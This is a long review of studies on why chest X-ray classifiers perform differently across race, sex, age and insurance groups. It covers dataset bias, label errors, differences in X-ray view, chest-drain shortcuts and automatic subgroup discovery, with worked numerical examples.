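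In the other letter, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) name three differences between patient groups that could have produced the result: who the patients are, how common each disease is, and how accurately doctors diagnosed them. They also point to errors in the software that extracted the labels, which they consider especially worrying for the smallest groups.

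#### Prevalence

Their best evidence on prevalence comes from CheXpert, where "no finding" is much more common among younger women.

| Women in CheXpert labeled "no finding" | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

Bernhardt and colleagues expect a single threshold to produce unequal error rates in groups this different. They don't calculate how unequal, but Bayes' rule allows a rough estimate. This estimate assumes a calibrated model that can tell the groups apart, with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.87 for "no finding", which is typical for CheXpert. If the model underdiagnoses 20% of sick White women over 40, it should underdiagnose about 38% of those under 40. Differences in prevalence alone could therefore cause a very large gap by age.

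The same calculation gives a smaller gap by race. If the rate were 20% for White women under 40, it would be about 28% for Black women under 40. Both groups are in the same age band, so adjusting for age would not remove this gap.

In their letter, Bernhardt and colleagues consider such gaps correctable, because similar images still carry the same label in every group. Developers could resample the data, reweight the training or adjust the thresholds. But if doctors have underdiagnosed a group, similar images carry different labels in different groups. Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the most effective remedy in that case, and perhaps the only one.

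#### Biased labels in the test data

The letter's most original argument is about the test images, which came from the same hospitals as the training images and therefore contain the same diagnostic mistakes. If a group has 200 sick and 100 healthy patients, and the reports wrongly describe 20 of the sick patients as having no finding, the dataset contains 180 images labeled with disease and 120 labeled "no finding".

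| | Model that reads every image correctly | Model that copies the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients it actually misses | 0 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Measured underdiagnosis rate | 0 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Measured overdiagnosis rate | 20 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

If the test labels contain underdiagnosis, a model that reproduces it exactly gets a perfect score, and a model that diagnoses correctly appears to make mistakes. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that interpreting the measured gap as underdiagnosis requires assuming that the test labels are mostly right. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would be mostly right too, and the model could hardly have learned underdiagnosis from them.

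The possibility that an accurate model was tested on biased labels is a serious problem for the claim that the models copied doctors' biases, but it can't be the main explanation for the actual results. In the table, the accurate model appears to overdiagnose the group that doctors underdiagnosed, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found less overdiagnosis in the groups with more underdiagnosis.

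A model that had partly learned the doctors' bias would produce the reported pattern, because it would label that group "no finding" too often. An unbiased model would produce the same pattern if the group really were healthier. The error rates would look the same either way, and only better labels could distinguish the two cases.

#### The defence of the original result

The original study already contains an answer to part of the criticism. In triage, a sick patient labeled "no finding" waits longer whether the error comes from prevalence, age or a biased report. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that patients could be harmed just as badly, and they don't claim that the models are fair.

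The original study also addressed confounding by age in its insurance comparison by excluding Medicare patients. Later figures from Lotfinia and colleagues support this choice. In their test data from the two American hospitals, patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of Medicare images, compared with 28% of Medicaid images and 32% of images from privately insured patients. The remaining insurance groups are therefore fairly similar in age, at least by this measure. The original study made no such correction when comparing racial groups.

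The critics were right that the 2021 results can't identify a cause. But the finding that a shared threshold misses more sick patients in some groups still holds, if the labels are accurate enough to count those patients.

### Matching the test patients

The year before the letters appeared, all three Imperial College London researchers behind the second one had tried to measure how much of the gap comes from the mix of test patients. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) trained DenseNet-121 networks on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and tested each twice. Their paper, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, is the preprint of *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023).

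The first test used the original images. For the second, the researchers resampled the images with replacement to represent White, Asian and Black patients equally and to control for differences in age and disease prevalence between these groups. They set the decision threshold so that 20% of all images without a given label were classified as having it. For "no finding", this means an overall underdiagnosis rate of 20%.

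| Label and data | Measure | Original test images, White / Black | Matched test images, White / Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | Underdiagnosis rate | 20% / 23% | 20% / 20% |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | Underdiagnosis rate | 19% / 25% | 20% / 21% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | Sensitivity | 77% / 71% | 78% / 72% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | False positive rate | 21% / 16% | 21% / 18% |
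| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | Sensitivity | 84% / 79% | 85% / 80% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | False positive rate | 22% / 15% | 22% / 16% |

The racial gap in underdiagnosis disappeared in CheXpert and shrank from six points to one in MIMIC-CXR. This strongly supports the critics, since the original dispute was about the "no finding" label. The gap in effusion sensitivity didn't shrink in either dataset.

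Age matching probably accounts for most of the change in the "no finding" gaps. Making effusions equally common in each group's test images does not by itself change sensitivity, which is calculated only among images that have the finding. The same is true of the other error rates. Prevalence matching can still matter for "no finding" because it can change the mix of diseases among the sick patients, and some diseases are easier to detect than others. Glocker and colleagues adjusted for age and prevalence together, so their results don't separate the two effects.

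#### Is the model worse at detecting effusions in Black patients?

Glocker and colleagues conclude from the remaining gap that the models are worse at detecting effusions in Black patients, but their evidence is thin. In the matched CheXpert images, the AUROC was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients. In MIMIC-CXR, it was 0.90 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients, so the model ranked Black patients' images at least as well as White patients' images there.

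Even the CheXpert difference could be due to chance. The 95% interval for Black patients' AUROC narrowed from 0.85–0.88 on the original images to 0.84–0.85 on the matched ones, although matching added no patients. The test set has 2,746 images from 879 Black patients. If the matched test set was as large as the original, each of these images appeared between four and five times on average, and the calculation counted the copies as independent data.

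The fall in sensitivity is more convincing because it is about the same size in both hospitals and the false positive rate falls with it. A downward shift in scores would lower both rates, and the training data give a reason to expect one. In CheXpert, effusions appear in 41% of White patients' training images and 33% of Black patients', and the difference is larger in MIMIC-CXR. Matching the test images does not change what a network learned from these differences.

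Bayes' rule again gives a rough estimate of how large the shift should be, assuming a calibrated network recognises race, separates sick from healthy patients equally well in both groups, and has normally distributed scores. Under these assumptions, the error rates for White patients imply a specific sensitivity and false positive rate for Black patients. Glocker and colleagues also trained a second kind of network to predict race and sex along with disease, which allows a test of this estimate on a network that certainly has information about race. The table gives sensitivity followed by the false positive rate for effusion on the original test images.

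| Network and data | White patients | Black patients, expected from prevalence | Black patients, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease only, CheXpert | 77% / 21% | 70% / 15% | 71% / 16% |
| Disease only, MIMIC-CXR | 84% / 22% | 74% / 13% | 79% / 15% |
| Disease, race and sex, CheXpert | 77% / 21% | 70% / 15% | 69% / 15% |
| Disease, race and sex, MIMIC-CXR | 86% / 23% | 76% / 13% | 74% / 11% |

The actual rates are close to the expected ones. In MIMIC-CXR, the network that had learned to recognise race had a sensitivity gap of 12 points, compared with 5 for the ordinary network, while its AUROC for effusion stayed at 0.90. So the difference in effusion prevalence in the training data is large enough to explain the original gap without the model being any worse at recognising effusions in Black patients. This doesn't prove that the difference causes the gap, because some of the difference comes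 from age, and biased effusion labels could shift the scores in the same way.

Glocker and colleagues found similar gaps whichever hospital's data they trained on, and suggested that the test patients were responsible. But Black patients had fewer effusions and more "no finding" labels in both training sets, which weakens this argument because a network could have learned the same shift at either hospital.

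Matching images by race can also create a gap between women and men. In the original CheXpert images, the network correctly identified 79% of "no finding" images for both women and men. In the images matched by race, it identified 78% for women and 82% for men.

#### Looking inside the network

Glocker and colleagues then tested whether the network's internal features contained information about race and sex. They used a common method, freezing the trained disease network and fitting a new last layer to predict race from its 1,024 features. On CheXpert, this gave AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80 across racial groups. But a network trained only on everyday photographs did about as well (0.77 to 0.79), and a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. Success on this test therefore can't show that a network learned about race while learning to detect disease, let alone that it uses race in its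 predictions.

The researchers instead used principal component analysis to examine the directions in which the features vary most. In the disease network, the direction with the most variation separated images by disease. They saw no obvious separation by race or sex along it, but younger patients clustered at the "no finding" end. This fits the matching result, where age seems to have caused much of the "no finding" gap.

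In the network trained on all three tasks, the direction with the most variation separated men from women, the second separated patients by disease, and the third and fourth mostly separated racial groups. These directions are at right angles by construction. Glocker and colleagues take the split of sex, disease and race across different directions as a sign that the features most useful for race and sex are largely unrelated to those for disease.

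The plots are a weak test for the small shifts that matter here, because a classifier's output is a weighted sum of all the features, and a slight dependence on race in that sum need not be visible in the main directions. The network's final effusion scores did show a small shift for Black patients, which a statistical test confirmed. The three-task network had the largest effusion gap in MIMIC-CXR, so clear separation in the features evidently does not guarantee equal error rates. Glocker and colleagues caution that their method could miss weak relationships.

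### Insurance and race within age bands

Lotfinia and colleagues compared groups separately in four age bands (under 40, 40 to 59, 60 to 79, and 80 or over) instead of resampling patients. In each band they subtracted the lowest group value from the highest, then averaged these gaps over all bands and hospitals. A gap in one band can't cancel an opposite gap in another, as it can with standardisation. The table shows how many of the 117 models had a significant average gap.

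| Patients compared within the same | Insurance, AUROC | Insurance, false positive rate | Race, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 59 | 116 | 114 |
| Hospital and X-ray view | 38 | 117 | 102 |
| Hospital and age band | 0 | 18 | 103 |
| Hospital, X-ray view and age band | 0 | 38 | 88 |

Comparing patients within the same age band removed most of the significant insurance gaps but few of the race gaps. Patients in the same band can still differ in age by almost 20 years, but this is unlikely to explain the remaining race gaps, because the insurance groups differ much more in age than the racial groups do, and the same bands removed most of the insurance gaps.

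The direction of the race gaps is also fairly stable. In MIMIC-CXR, Hispanic patients had the lowest false positive rate in 70 to 82 of the 117 models for each of the three age bands below 80. Among patients aged 80 or over, Black patients had the lowest rate in 74 models.

Gaps between insurance groups may remain after accounting for age, even though they are no longer statistically significant. The median gap in false positive rate fell from 8.9 to 6.3 percentage points when patients were compared within age bands, while the gap expected by chance rose from 2.0 to 5.4 points because the groups were smaller. A real difference of around three points in each band would be compatible with these figures. The comparison also includes Medicare patients, who are much older than the others, so it provides little evidence on whether the 2021 finding about Medicaid, which excluded Medicare, would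 hold after adjusting for age.

These results concern false alarms, whereas the 2021 dispute was about missed disease. The race gap in sensitivity was significant in at most 6 of the 117 models in each of the four comparisons. The race gap in AUROC was never significant, but the strictest comparison could have detected only a very large gap, above about 0.14.

This analysis also did not hold prevalence constant. Bernhardt and colleagues' figures for women under 40 show that racial groups of similar age can differ in how often they have a finding, and a model may have learned that difference. Because race gaps remain, the mix of age bands can't be their main cause, but differences in prevalence could be.

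### Which covariates should researchers adjust for?

Adjusting for every recorded covariate can hide the harm that the comparison was meant to find, because some of those covariates are part of how a group comes to be treated worse.

*Surgical data science* defines confounding as the result of uncontrolled variables "that are not mediators of the effect under study". A mediator is a step in the chain from cause to effect. For example, poor insurance might delay care, leaving patients sicker by the time they have an X-ray, and the classifier might do worse on very sick patients because tubes and other abnormalities crowd the image. Severity would then be a mediator between insurance and missed disease.

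In a hypothetical example, a model detects 85% of effusions in moderately ill patients and 65% in severely ill ones. If 20% of well-insured and 50% of poorly insured effusion patients are severely ill and the rest are moderately ill, the model's sensitivity is 81% for well-insured patients and 75% for poorly insured ones. Standardising by severity removes the gap. A developer could correctly report that the model is equally sensitive for equally sick patients in both groups, but the hospital would still miss six more effusion patients per 100 in the poorly insured group because of unequal access to care.

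A model's sensitivity may also be higher in a group that reaches hospital late, because effusions that have had longer to grow are easier to see. Neither the raw figure nor the adjusted one includes the harm that the delay does to these patients.

Adjusting for age is usually easier to defend than adjusting for disease prevalence, because race and insurance don't change how old someone is. But hospital patients are a selected group. If worse health brings some groups to hospital at younger ages, their age mix is partly a result of inequality too. Adjusting for age is still a useful way to test whether the model performs equally well across groups for patients of the same age, but it doesn't prove that the original gap was harmless.

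#### The same data, different causes

In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) argue that statistics alone can't settle which differences a model should reproduce. They separate differences in how common a disease is from differences in how it looks in the image and differences in how doctors label it. For each kind, they give one example in which a model should use the difference and one in which it should not.

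| What differs between groups | A difference the model should use | A difference it should not use |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to dermatologists changes which patients enter a skin cancer dataset |
| Appearance | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease |
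| Labelling | Doctors consider age when telling osteoporosis from similar diseases | Software labels X-ray reports less accurately in some languages |

The two examples in each row can produce identical patterns in the data. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting where the model might be used and asking whether the difference would still exist there. By this test, a chest X-ray model should generally use the fact that effusions are more common in older patients.

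The test is harder to apply to race. Suppose cardiomegaly is more common in Black patients because fewer of them get good treatment for high blood pressure. The difference would be unjust but real, and a model that ignored it would underestimate Black patients' risk. Whether the difference "would still exist" depends on whether we imagine a hospital with accurate records or a society with equal healthcare. Only imagining the hospital with accurate records would help a doctor interpret an X-ray today.

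#### What an adjusted comparison can miss

Comparing patients with the same true diagnosis may not remove a gap if the model can recognise the group, or if the disease looks different between groups. In those cases, Pfohl and colleagues suggest comparing patients with the same score. If 30% of White patients with a score of 0.3 have an effusion, but 40% of Black patients with that score do, the model underestimates risk for Black patients. If 30% of both groups do, the score corresponds to the same risk in each, and a gap in sensitivity can come from a real difference in risk. This check would help with the effusion gap that remained after matching, though biased labels would distort it too.

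A model can pass such a check and still be poorly trained. Pfohl and colleagues warn that an adjusted comparison may not distinguish a gap that even the best possible model would have from one caused by poor training. In the first example in this section, sensitivity might be 60% in younger patients because effusions are hard to see at that age, or because the training data included too few young patients. The age-adjusted gap is zero in both cases, but more training images would help only in the second. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend reporting adjusted results alongside unadjusted ones. They tested their methods on simulated data and US census records, not on medical images.

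Adjustment also can't correct for patients missing from the comparison. If the chance of entering a dataset depends on both diagnosis and group, a model can be well calibrated for every group in the data and still be miscalibrated for some of those groups outside it. This could affect the MIMIC-CXR results by race. Lotfinia and colleagues, for example, took race from hospital admission records and excluded patients whose race was missing. If Black and White patients with the same disease were not equally likely to be admitted, matching the remaining patients by age would not correct for that difference.

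## Do differences in how the image was taken explain the gaps?

Two patients of the same age can have very different X-rays. One may stand for a PA image, while the other has an AP image taken in bed in intensive care, with tubes and cables across the chest. If one patient group has bedside X-rays like this more often, its images will differ from those of other groups even when the diseases are the same. The machines can also differ between departments, as they did between the wards and the emergency department at Mount Sinai, so a group that gets more of its care in an emergency department will have more of its X-rays taken on that department's machines.

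### Bedside images are harder to read

Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, tested CheXNet on 563 upright PA images from an emergency unit and on bedside AP images of 166 mostly critically ill patients. Its AUROC for pleural effusion was 0.90 on the upright images and 0.76 on the bedside images. Radiologists also scored lower on the bedside images, where one reached 0.71, than on the upright images, where a group of trainees reached 0.97. Part of the drop probably comes from the labels. Radiologists labeled the upright images from the X-rays themselves, but the bedside labels came from CT scans, which can show fluid that an X-ray misses.

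Researchers can also compare views within one dataset. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a network to detect cardiomegaly in CheXpert Plus and tested it on 22,281 images. About 84% of the frontal test images were AP.

| Test images | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 6% | 0.86 |
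| PA view | 59% | 7% | 0.90 |
| AP view | 46% | 6% | 0.85 |
| Side view | 45% | 6% | 0.84 |
| White patients | 43% | 6% | 0.85 |
| Black patients | 60% | 11% | 0.86 |

The model missed more enlarged hearts in AP images than in PA images, even though the heart looks larger in AP images and we might expect more false alarms instead. Perhaps radiologists allow for the magnification when they write their reports, and the model learned to do the same from the labels. But the AUROC was also lower for AP images, so changing the threshold for them would not make the model perform as well as it does on PA images.

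### A separate threshold for each view

In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) linked image acquisition to the racial gap in underdiagnosis. Using two popular chest X-ray datasets, Lotter first showed that the way images are taken and processed influences models trained to predict a patient's race. These results partly reflected biases in the clinical datasets. For example, if one racial group has more bedside images, a model can use that difference to predict race.

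Lotter then calibrated the disease model without using demographic information, which reduced the underdiagnosis gap. Lotfinia and colleagues describe the method as choosing a separate decision threshold for each view.

As an invented example, suppose a model uses the same threshold for all images and labels 30% of sick patients' PA images "no finding", but only 15% of their AP images. Suppose also that PA images make up 60% of the sick patients' images in group 1 and 30% in group 2.

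| Underdiagnosis rate | PA images | AP images | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 30% | 15% | 24% | 19.5% |
| Separate threshold for each view | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Setting a separate threshold for each view removes the gap without requiring the hospital to know a patient's group, so it avoids the practical and ethical problems of setting thresholds by race. It also changes which patients the model misses, whereas comparing patients within each view changes only the reported figures.

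With that change, the model in the example misses 20% of sick bedside patients instead of 15%, and it raises more false alarms among patients who could stand. A hospital might reasonably decide that narrowing the gap between groups doesn't justify missing more disease in its sickest patients.

Separate thresholds also may not remove a gap that exists within each view. Much of the race gap in false positive rate seems to exist within views, since it remained significant in most of Lotfinia's models among patients with the same hospital and view. The gap between men and women was just as persistent, remaining significant in at least 101 of the 117 models however the patients were split.

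In CheXpert Plus, the view alone cannot explain the model's performance gaps between White and Black patients for cardiomegaly. If error rates depended only on the view, every group would have a sensitivity between 45% and 59% and a false positive rate of 6% or 7%. But the two groups' false positive rates differ by five percentage points, and their sensitivities differ by 17. Even if every Black patient had a PA image and every White patient a side view, the expected difference in sensitivity would be only 14 points. A more realistic difference of 20 percentage points in the share of PA rather than AP images would account for less than three points of the sensitivity gap.

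These results don't contradict Lotter's, which concern underdiagnosis. Neither Lotfinia's 13 findings nor the cardiomegaly model included the "no finding" label. View may matter more for that label, because few patients who need a bedside X-ray have a normal chest. But for individual findings, the difference between AP and PA images seems to explain only a small part of the race gaps.

### Chest drains and pneumothorax

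An X-ray can also show that treatment has begun. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air escape. In a dataset of old hospital images, many patients with a pneumothorax therefore already have a drain, and a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the air.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a reproduction of CheXNet. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes on ChestX-ray14 noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then checked the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains and found them in 80%.

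| Pneumothorax images | AUROC | Share of positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 0.87 | – |

The model did worst on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who most needed the diagnosis. Their condition can be life-threatening, whereas a pneumothorax with a drain has already been diagnosed and is usually under control. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a label covers distinct, unrecorded subgroups and the overall score hides a failure in one of them.

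The three AUROCs are not quite consistent. If all three were calculated with the same images without pneumothorax, the overall AUROC would be the average of the other two, weighted by the number of cases, or about 0.91. The sets of images without pneumothorax probably differed, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Rudolph and colleagues tested CheXNet on 6,258 bedside images from outside its training data and confirmed the problem. In this set, 73% of patients with a pneumothorax had a chest tube, compared with 13% of patients without a pneumothorax. The ranges below cover three sizes of pneumothorax.

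| Images with pneumothorax | Images without pneumothorax | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| With a tube | Without a tube | 0.80–0.88 |
| All | All | 0.72–0.82 |
| Without a tube | With a tube | 0.48–0.59 |

In the last row, CheXNet did little better than guessing. A tube in a patient without a pneumothorax raised the score about as much as an actual pneumothorax did. The AUROC was 0.55 even when the gap between the lung and the chest wall was more than 2 cm wide.

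Training a network with the pneumothorax outlined seems to narrow the performance gap between cases with and without a tube. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, compared two versions of a detector on bedside images. The first was trained on public images, with the pneumothorax outlined in about half of the positive cases. Its AUROC was 0.77 for pneumothoraces with a tube and 0.60 for those without. The second was trained with outlines for every positive case and reached 0.89 and 0.83, so the difference shrank from 0.17 to 0.06. But more than half of the second version's training images came from other clinical sites, which may explain some of the improvement.

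### Finding subgroups that nobody recorded

The radiologist who noticed the missing drains had to look through the model's errors by hand. Experts could instead list and label every important subgroup in advance, but this takes a lot of their time and can't reveal a subgroup nobody thought of. Automatic subgroup discovery, also called slice discovery, searches for groups of similar images on which a model does badly.

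Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used it to investigate why pneumothorax classifiers perform differently for men and women. Earlier research had found that the difference persisted after balancing the sexes in the training data, and that breast shadows did not explain it. Their method works as follows:

1. They run each image through the classifier and keep the features that its last layer receives.
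2. They compress these features to 128 numbers, using an extra layer trained on the same diagnosis so that information relevant to the model's answer is likely to survive.
3. They group images with similar numbers, treating images with and without the disease separately.
4. They rank the groups by Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's score and the correct answer (0 or 1).
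5. They compare the best and worst groups, looking for something that the images in each have in common.

The program can show that the classifier makes many errors on a group of images, but a person still has to work out why.

Among images with a pneumothorax in both ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, drains were unusually rare in the group on which the model performed worst. The model's scores were also higher for images with a drain, in both sexes and whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

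#### How drains can create a gap between men and women

A shortcut like this can produce a sex gap even if the model doesn't use the patient's sex. In the CheXpert images labeled for drains, half of the men and half of the women with a pneumothorax had a drain. Among patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one, so a drain is a less reliable clue in men. A program that checked only for a drain would have an AUROC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women (0.5 plus half the difference between the drain rates in patients with and without a pneumothorax).

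Olesen and colleagues tested their explanation by making drains equally common in the male and female test images. The difference in AUROC between the sexes was significant before this change (p < 0.001) but not after it (p > 0.1). They conclude that drains cause a large part of the gap.

This is a good test of a specific cause, but it uses only 972 CheXpert images labeled for drains, some by non-experts. Other diseases also differed between the best and worst groups, and the researchers didn't test whether these contributed. The drain labels are also uncertain, since they mark drains in less than half of the ChestX-ray14 pneumothorax images, compared with 80% in Oakden-Rayner's test set.

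The direction of such a gap can vary between hospitals. In ChestX-ray14, 49.5% of men with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women. If drains were equally common among men and women without a pneumothorax, the shortcut would favour men in this dataset. In CheXpert, it should favour women.

The same method suggested a new shortcut for atelectasis. Among images without atelectasis, ECG cables appeared in 95% of a sample from the worst group and 10% of a sample from the best. Among images with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% of the worst group's sample and 99% of the best group's. We would expect both results if the model treated cables as a sign of the disease. But the researchers did not show that the cables cause a sex gap.

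### What discovery added in CheXpert Plus

CheXpert Plus is a demanding test for subgroup discovery because it already includes so much metadata. If the recorded covariates captured every important difference, subgroup discovery would add little.

Bissoto and colleagues first compared groups defined by metadata, including age, sex, race, body mass index, view and other findings. Sensitivity for cardiomegaly ranged from 39% to 60% across these groups. They then sorted the images into 15 new groups using the cardiomegaly model's scores and features from CLIP, a network trained on general images and text. They fitted the new groups on one set of images, then assigned the test images to them without using the correct diagnoses. Sensitivity across the new groups ranged from 10% to 98%.

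| Discovered group | What its images had in common | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | High model scores | 98% | 98% | 0.67 |
| A10 | Pacemakers, PA view, high scores | 77% | 24% | 0.87 |
| A4 | Support devices | 39% | 4% | 0.87 |
| A14 | Support devices | 15% | 2% | 0.82 |
| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 10% | 5% | 0.77 |

A5, the most extreme group, stands out at least partly because the method used the model's scores to form the groups. It consists almost entirely of images that the model called positive, so the model correctly detects nearly every sick patient in it and raises a false alarm for nearly every other patient, whatever else the images have in common. A5's accuracy was 61%, the lowest of any group, but the model's overall error rates imply that roughly 60% of all its positive results should be correct. A5 was also the only group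 with a significant difference in AUROC, but grouping images with similar scores tends to lower AUROC by itself.

A10 is more informative because its sensitivity and false positive rate are both much higher than for the whole test set, while its AUROC is about the same. The model apparently gives these images higher scores but ranks them almost as well. This is the same threshold problem, but in a group defined partly by a device instead of by race. A0 suggests a different danger, since the model missed about 90% of the enlarged hearts in that group. The 95% interval for its sensitivity is roughly 0% to 20%, so the problem is probably real, though the exact rate is uncertain.

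Bissoto and colleagues treated images as independent when testing these differences, so some of the 11 groups with a significant difference in accuracy may not show one in a test that resamples patients.

#### Are the discovered groups real?

Nobody knows the correct subgroups in a hospital dataset, so the researchers checked the discovered ones in several ways, first by comparing each group's metadata with that of all the other images. View and other acquisition details had the strongest associations, and frontal and side views rarely ended up in the same group. Sex had a mild association with five groups. The only racial category with a notable association was Pacific Islander, in A10. The grouping therefore seems to depend more on how an image was taken than on who the patient is. That doesn't prove that acquisition differences cause more errors, because CLIP's features would separate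 frontal from side views even if the model performed equally well on both.

The second check added two artificial marks to the images, a pattern of bright vertical lines and a hospital tag. In the training data, each mark appeared in 80% of images with cardiomegaly and 20% of those without. The method received no information about the marks but still separated the images into those with neither mark, only the lines, only the tag, and both. It also recovered the large differences in accuracy between these four groups, which an analysis of only one mark missed. The method can therefore work when the hidden feature is conspicuous and strongly tied to the diagnosis, but subtler differences would be harder to find.

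Repeating the analysis with BiomedCLIP, a network trained on biomedical images and text, again produced a group of high-scoring images with an accuracy of 61% and a group with many pacemakers. Four other groups were now associated with lung diseases, and the link with body mass index disappeared. The pacemaker group is therefore better supported than the group of men with a high body mass index.

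Finally, they retrained the model to do better on A10, hoping this would help patients with pacemakers. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity (how often the model calls an image negative when the finding is absent), rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. They had pacemaker labels for only 200 test images, so this improvement could easily be due to chance.

Several groups remained unexplained. A4 and A14 both contain many support devices, yet their sensitivities differ by 24 percentage points, and no recorded covariate accounts for the difference. Some of these groups may have no single explanation. *LADDER* (2024), which proposes a competing method, reports that clustering images directly in the feature space of a model like CLIP often produces incoherent groups.

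Even a coherent group may not show which part of the image misleads the model. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) instead groups images by the regions that influence the model's answer. For each image, it compares these regions with those used by a second model that predicts a patient attribute, such as sex, and a third trained to diagnose on data balanced by that attribute. This can show where a suspected shortcut lies in the image, but researchers must already know which attribute to test.

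## Are the labels equally accurate for every group?

A classifier's measured error rate depends on the labels as well as the model. If the labels miss more disease in one group than in another, a model that works equally well for both can appear to favour one.

### How a report becomes a label

In most public datasets, the labels come from reports that radiologists wrote for the doctors who ordered the images. Software searches each report for a fixed list of findings. For CheXpert, it reads only the impression, the part of the report that summarises the main results. If the impression doesn't mention a finding, the software leaves that label blank, and researchers usually count blanks as negatives, as Lotfinia and colleagues still did in 2026. The "no finding" label is positive when the text mentions no abnormality. So if a radiologist leaves out a finding, researchers usually count the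 patient as not having it.

Radiologists often have good reasons to leave findings out of their reports. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) gives the example of a report that states only that nothing has changed since the last image. This probably affects many images in ChestX-ray14, since patients with more than ten X-rays supply 45% of the dataset. Radiologists also skip findings that don't matter to the doctor who requested the X-ray.

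Errors that differ between groups can enter at each step.

| Step | How groups could differ |
|---|---|
| Ordering the X-ray | Some patients with a disease never get an image, so they are missing from the dataset |
| Reading the image | Radiologists may overlook more disease in some groups, or judge the same image differently because of the patient's history |
| Writing the report | Patients with many repeat images have more known findings that nobody mentions again |
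| Extracting the labels | Software may make more mistakes on long or complicated reports, which sicker patients tend to have |

Some evidence suggests that access to imaging itself is unequal. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* cites a 2020 study by Ross and colleagues, which found that Black patients in emergency departments were less likely than White patients to receive diagnostic imaging, even after adjustment for other differences. Relabelling existing images cannot correct for this disparity.

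### What missing disease does to the measured rates

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 images, including 200 with an effusion. In both groups, a model detects 80% of the effusions and has a false positive rate of 10%. Group A's labels are all correct, but group B's reports leave out 50 of the 200 effusions.

| | Group A | Group B, if a random 50 are missing | Group B, if the 50 faintest are missing |
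|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled positive / negative | 200 / 800 | 150 / 850 | 150 / 850 |
| Labeled positive and flagged by the model | 160 | 120 | 140 |
| Labeled negative and flagged by the model | 80 | 120 | 100 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 93% |
| Measured false positive rate | 10% | 14% | 12% |

If the missing effusions are a random sample, sensitivity stays the same, but the model seems to raise more false alarms in group B because 40 of its correct detections are counted as false alarms. In the last column, the missing effusions are the 50 faintest, and the model detects only 20 of them. Most of its misses are then left out of the count, so its measured sensitivity is 13 points higher in group B. The model can therefore have its highest measured sensitivity in the group whose disease doctors overlook most.

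The same omissions in the training data also change the model. If reports leave out a random quarter of group B's effusions, an image from that group with a 60% chance of showing an effusion has only a 45% chance of being labelled with one. A network that fits the labels well and can recognise the group, or something closely related to it such as age, will score the image 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, it will flag a patient in group A when the chance of an effusion reaches 50%, but a patient in group B only when it reaches 67%. If the network can't tell the groups apart, it will underestimate the risk for both.

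Test images from the same hospital won't reveal this. Among group B's images with a score of 0.45, 45% will be labeled as having an effusion, so the model will look calibrated even though 60% of those patients have one. Oakden-Rayner warned of this problem three years before Bernhardt and colleagues raised it about the underdiagnosis study.

### How often are the labels wrong?

Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, checked 50 ChestX-ray14 images for each label to see whether the finding was there. The lenient rule accepted any image that could plausibly show the finding, and the clinical rule was closer to normal practice. The last column gives the accuracy the dataset's makers reported for their software, measured on a different collection.

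| Label | Correct, lenient rule | Correct, clinical rule | Reported by the makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| No finding | 76% | 62% | 87% |
| Pleural effusion | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Cardiomegaly | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | – |

The emphysema label failed because the software confused two conditions with similar names. In 86% of cases, the image showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin, instead of the lung disease.

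Among pneumothorax images without a chest drain, only 60% of the labels were correct. This might explain part of CheXNet's poor results on such images, but the figure probably comes from only about ten images, since 80% of the pneumothorax images had drains. Even the accuracy figures for whole labels are uncertain by up to 14 percentage points in either direction. Oakden-Rayner also checked only whether the recorded findings were present, and did not measure how many findings the labels had missed, which is the error that matters most for underdiagnosis.

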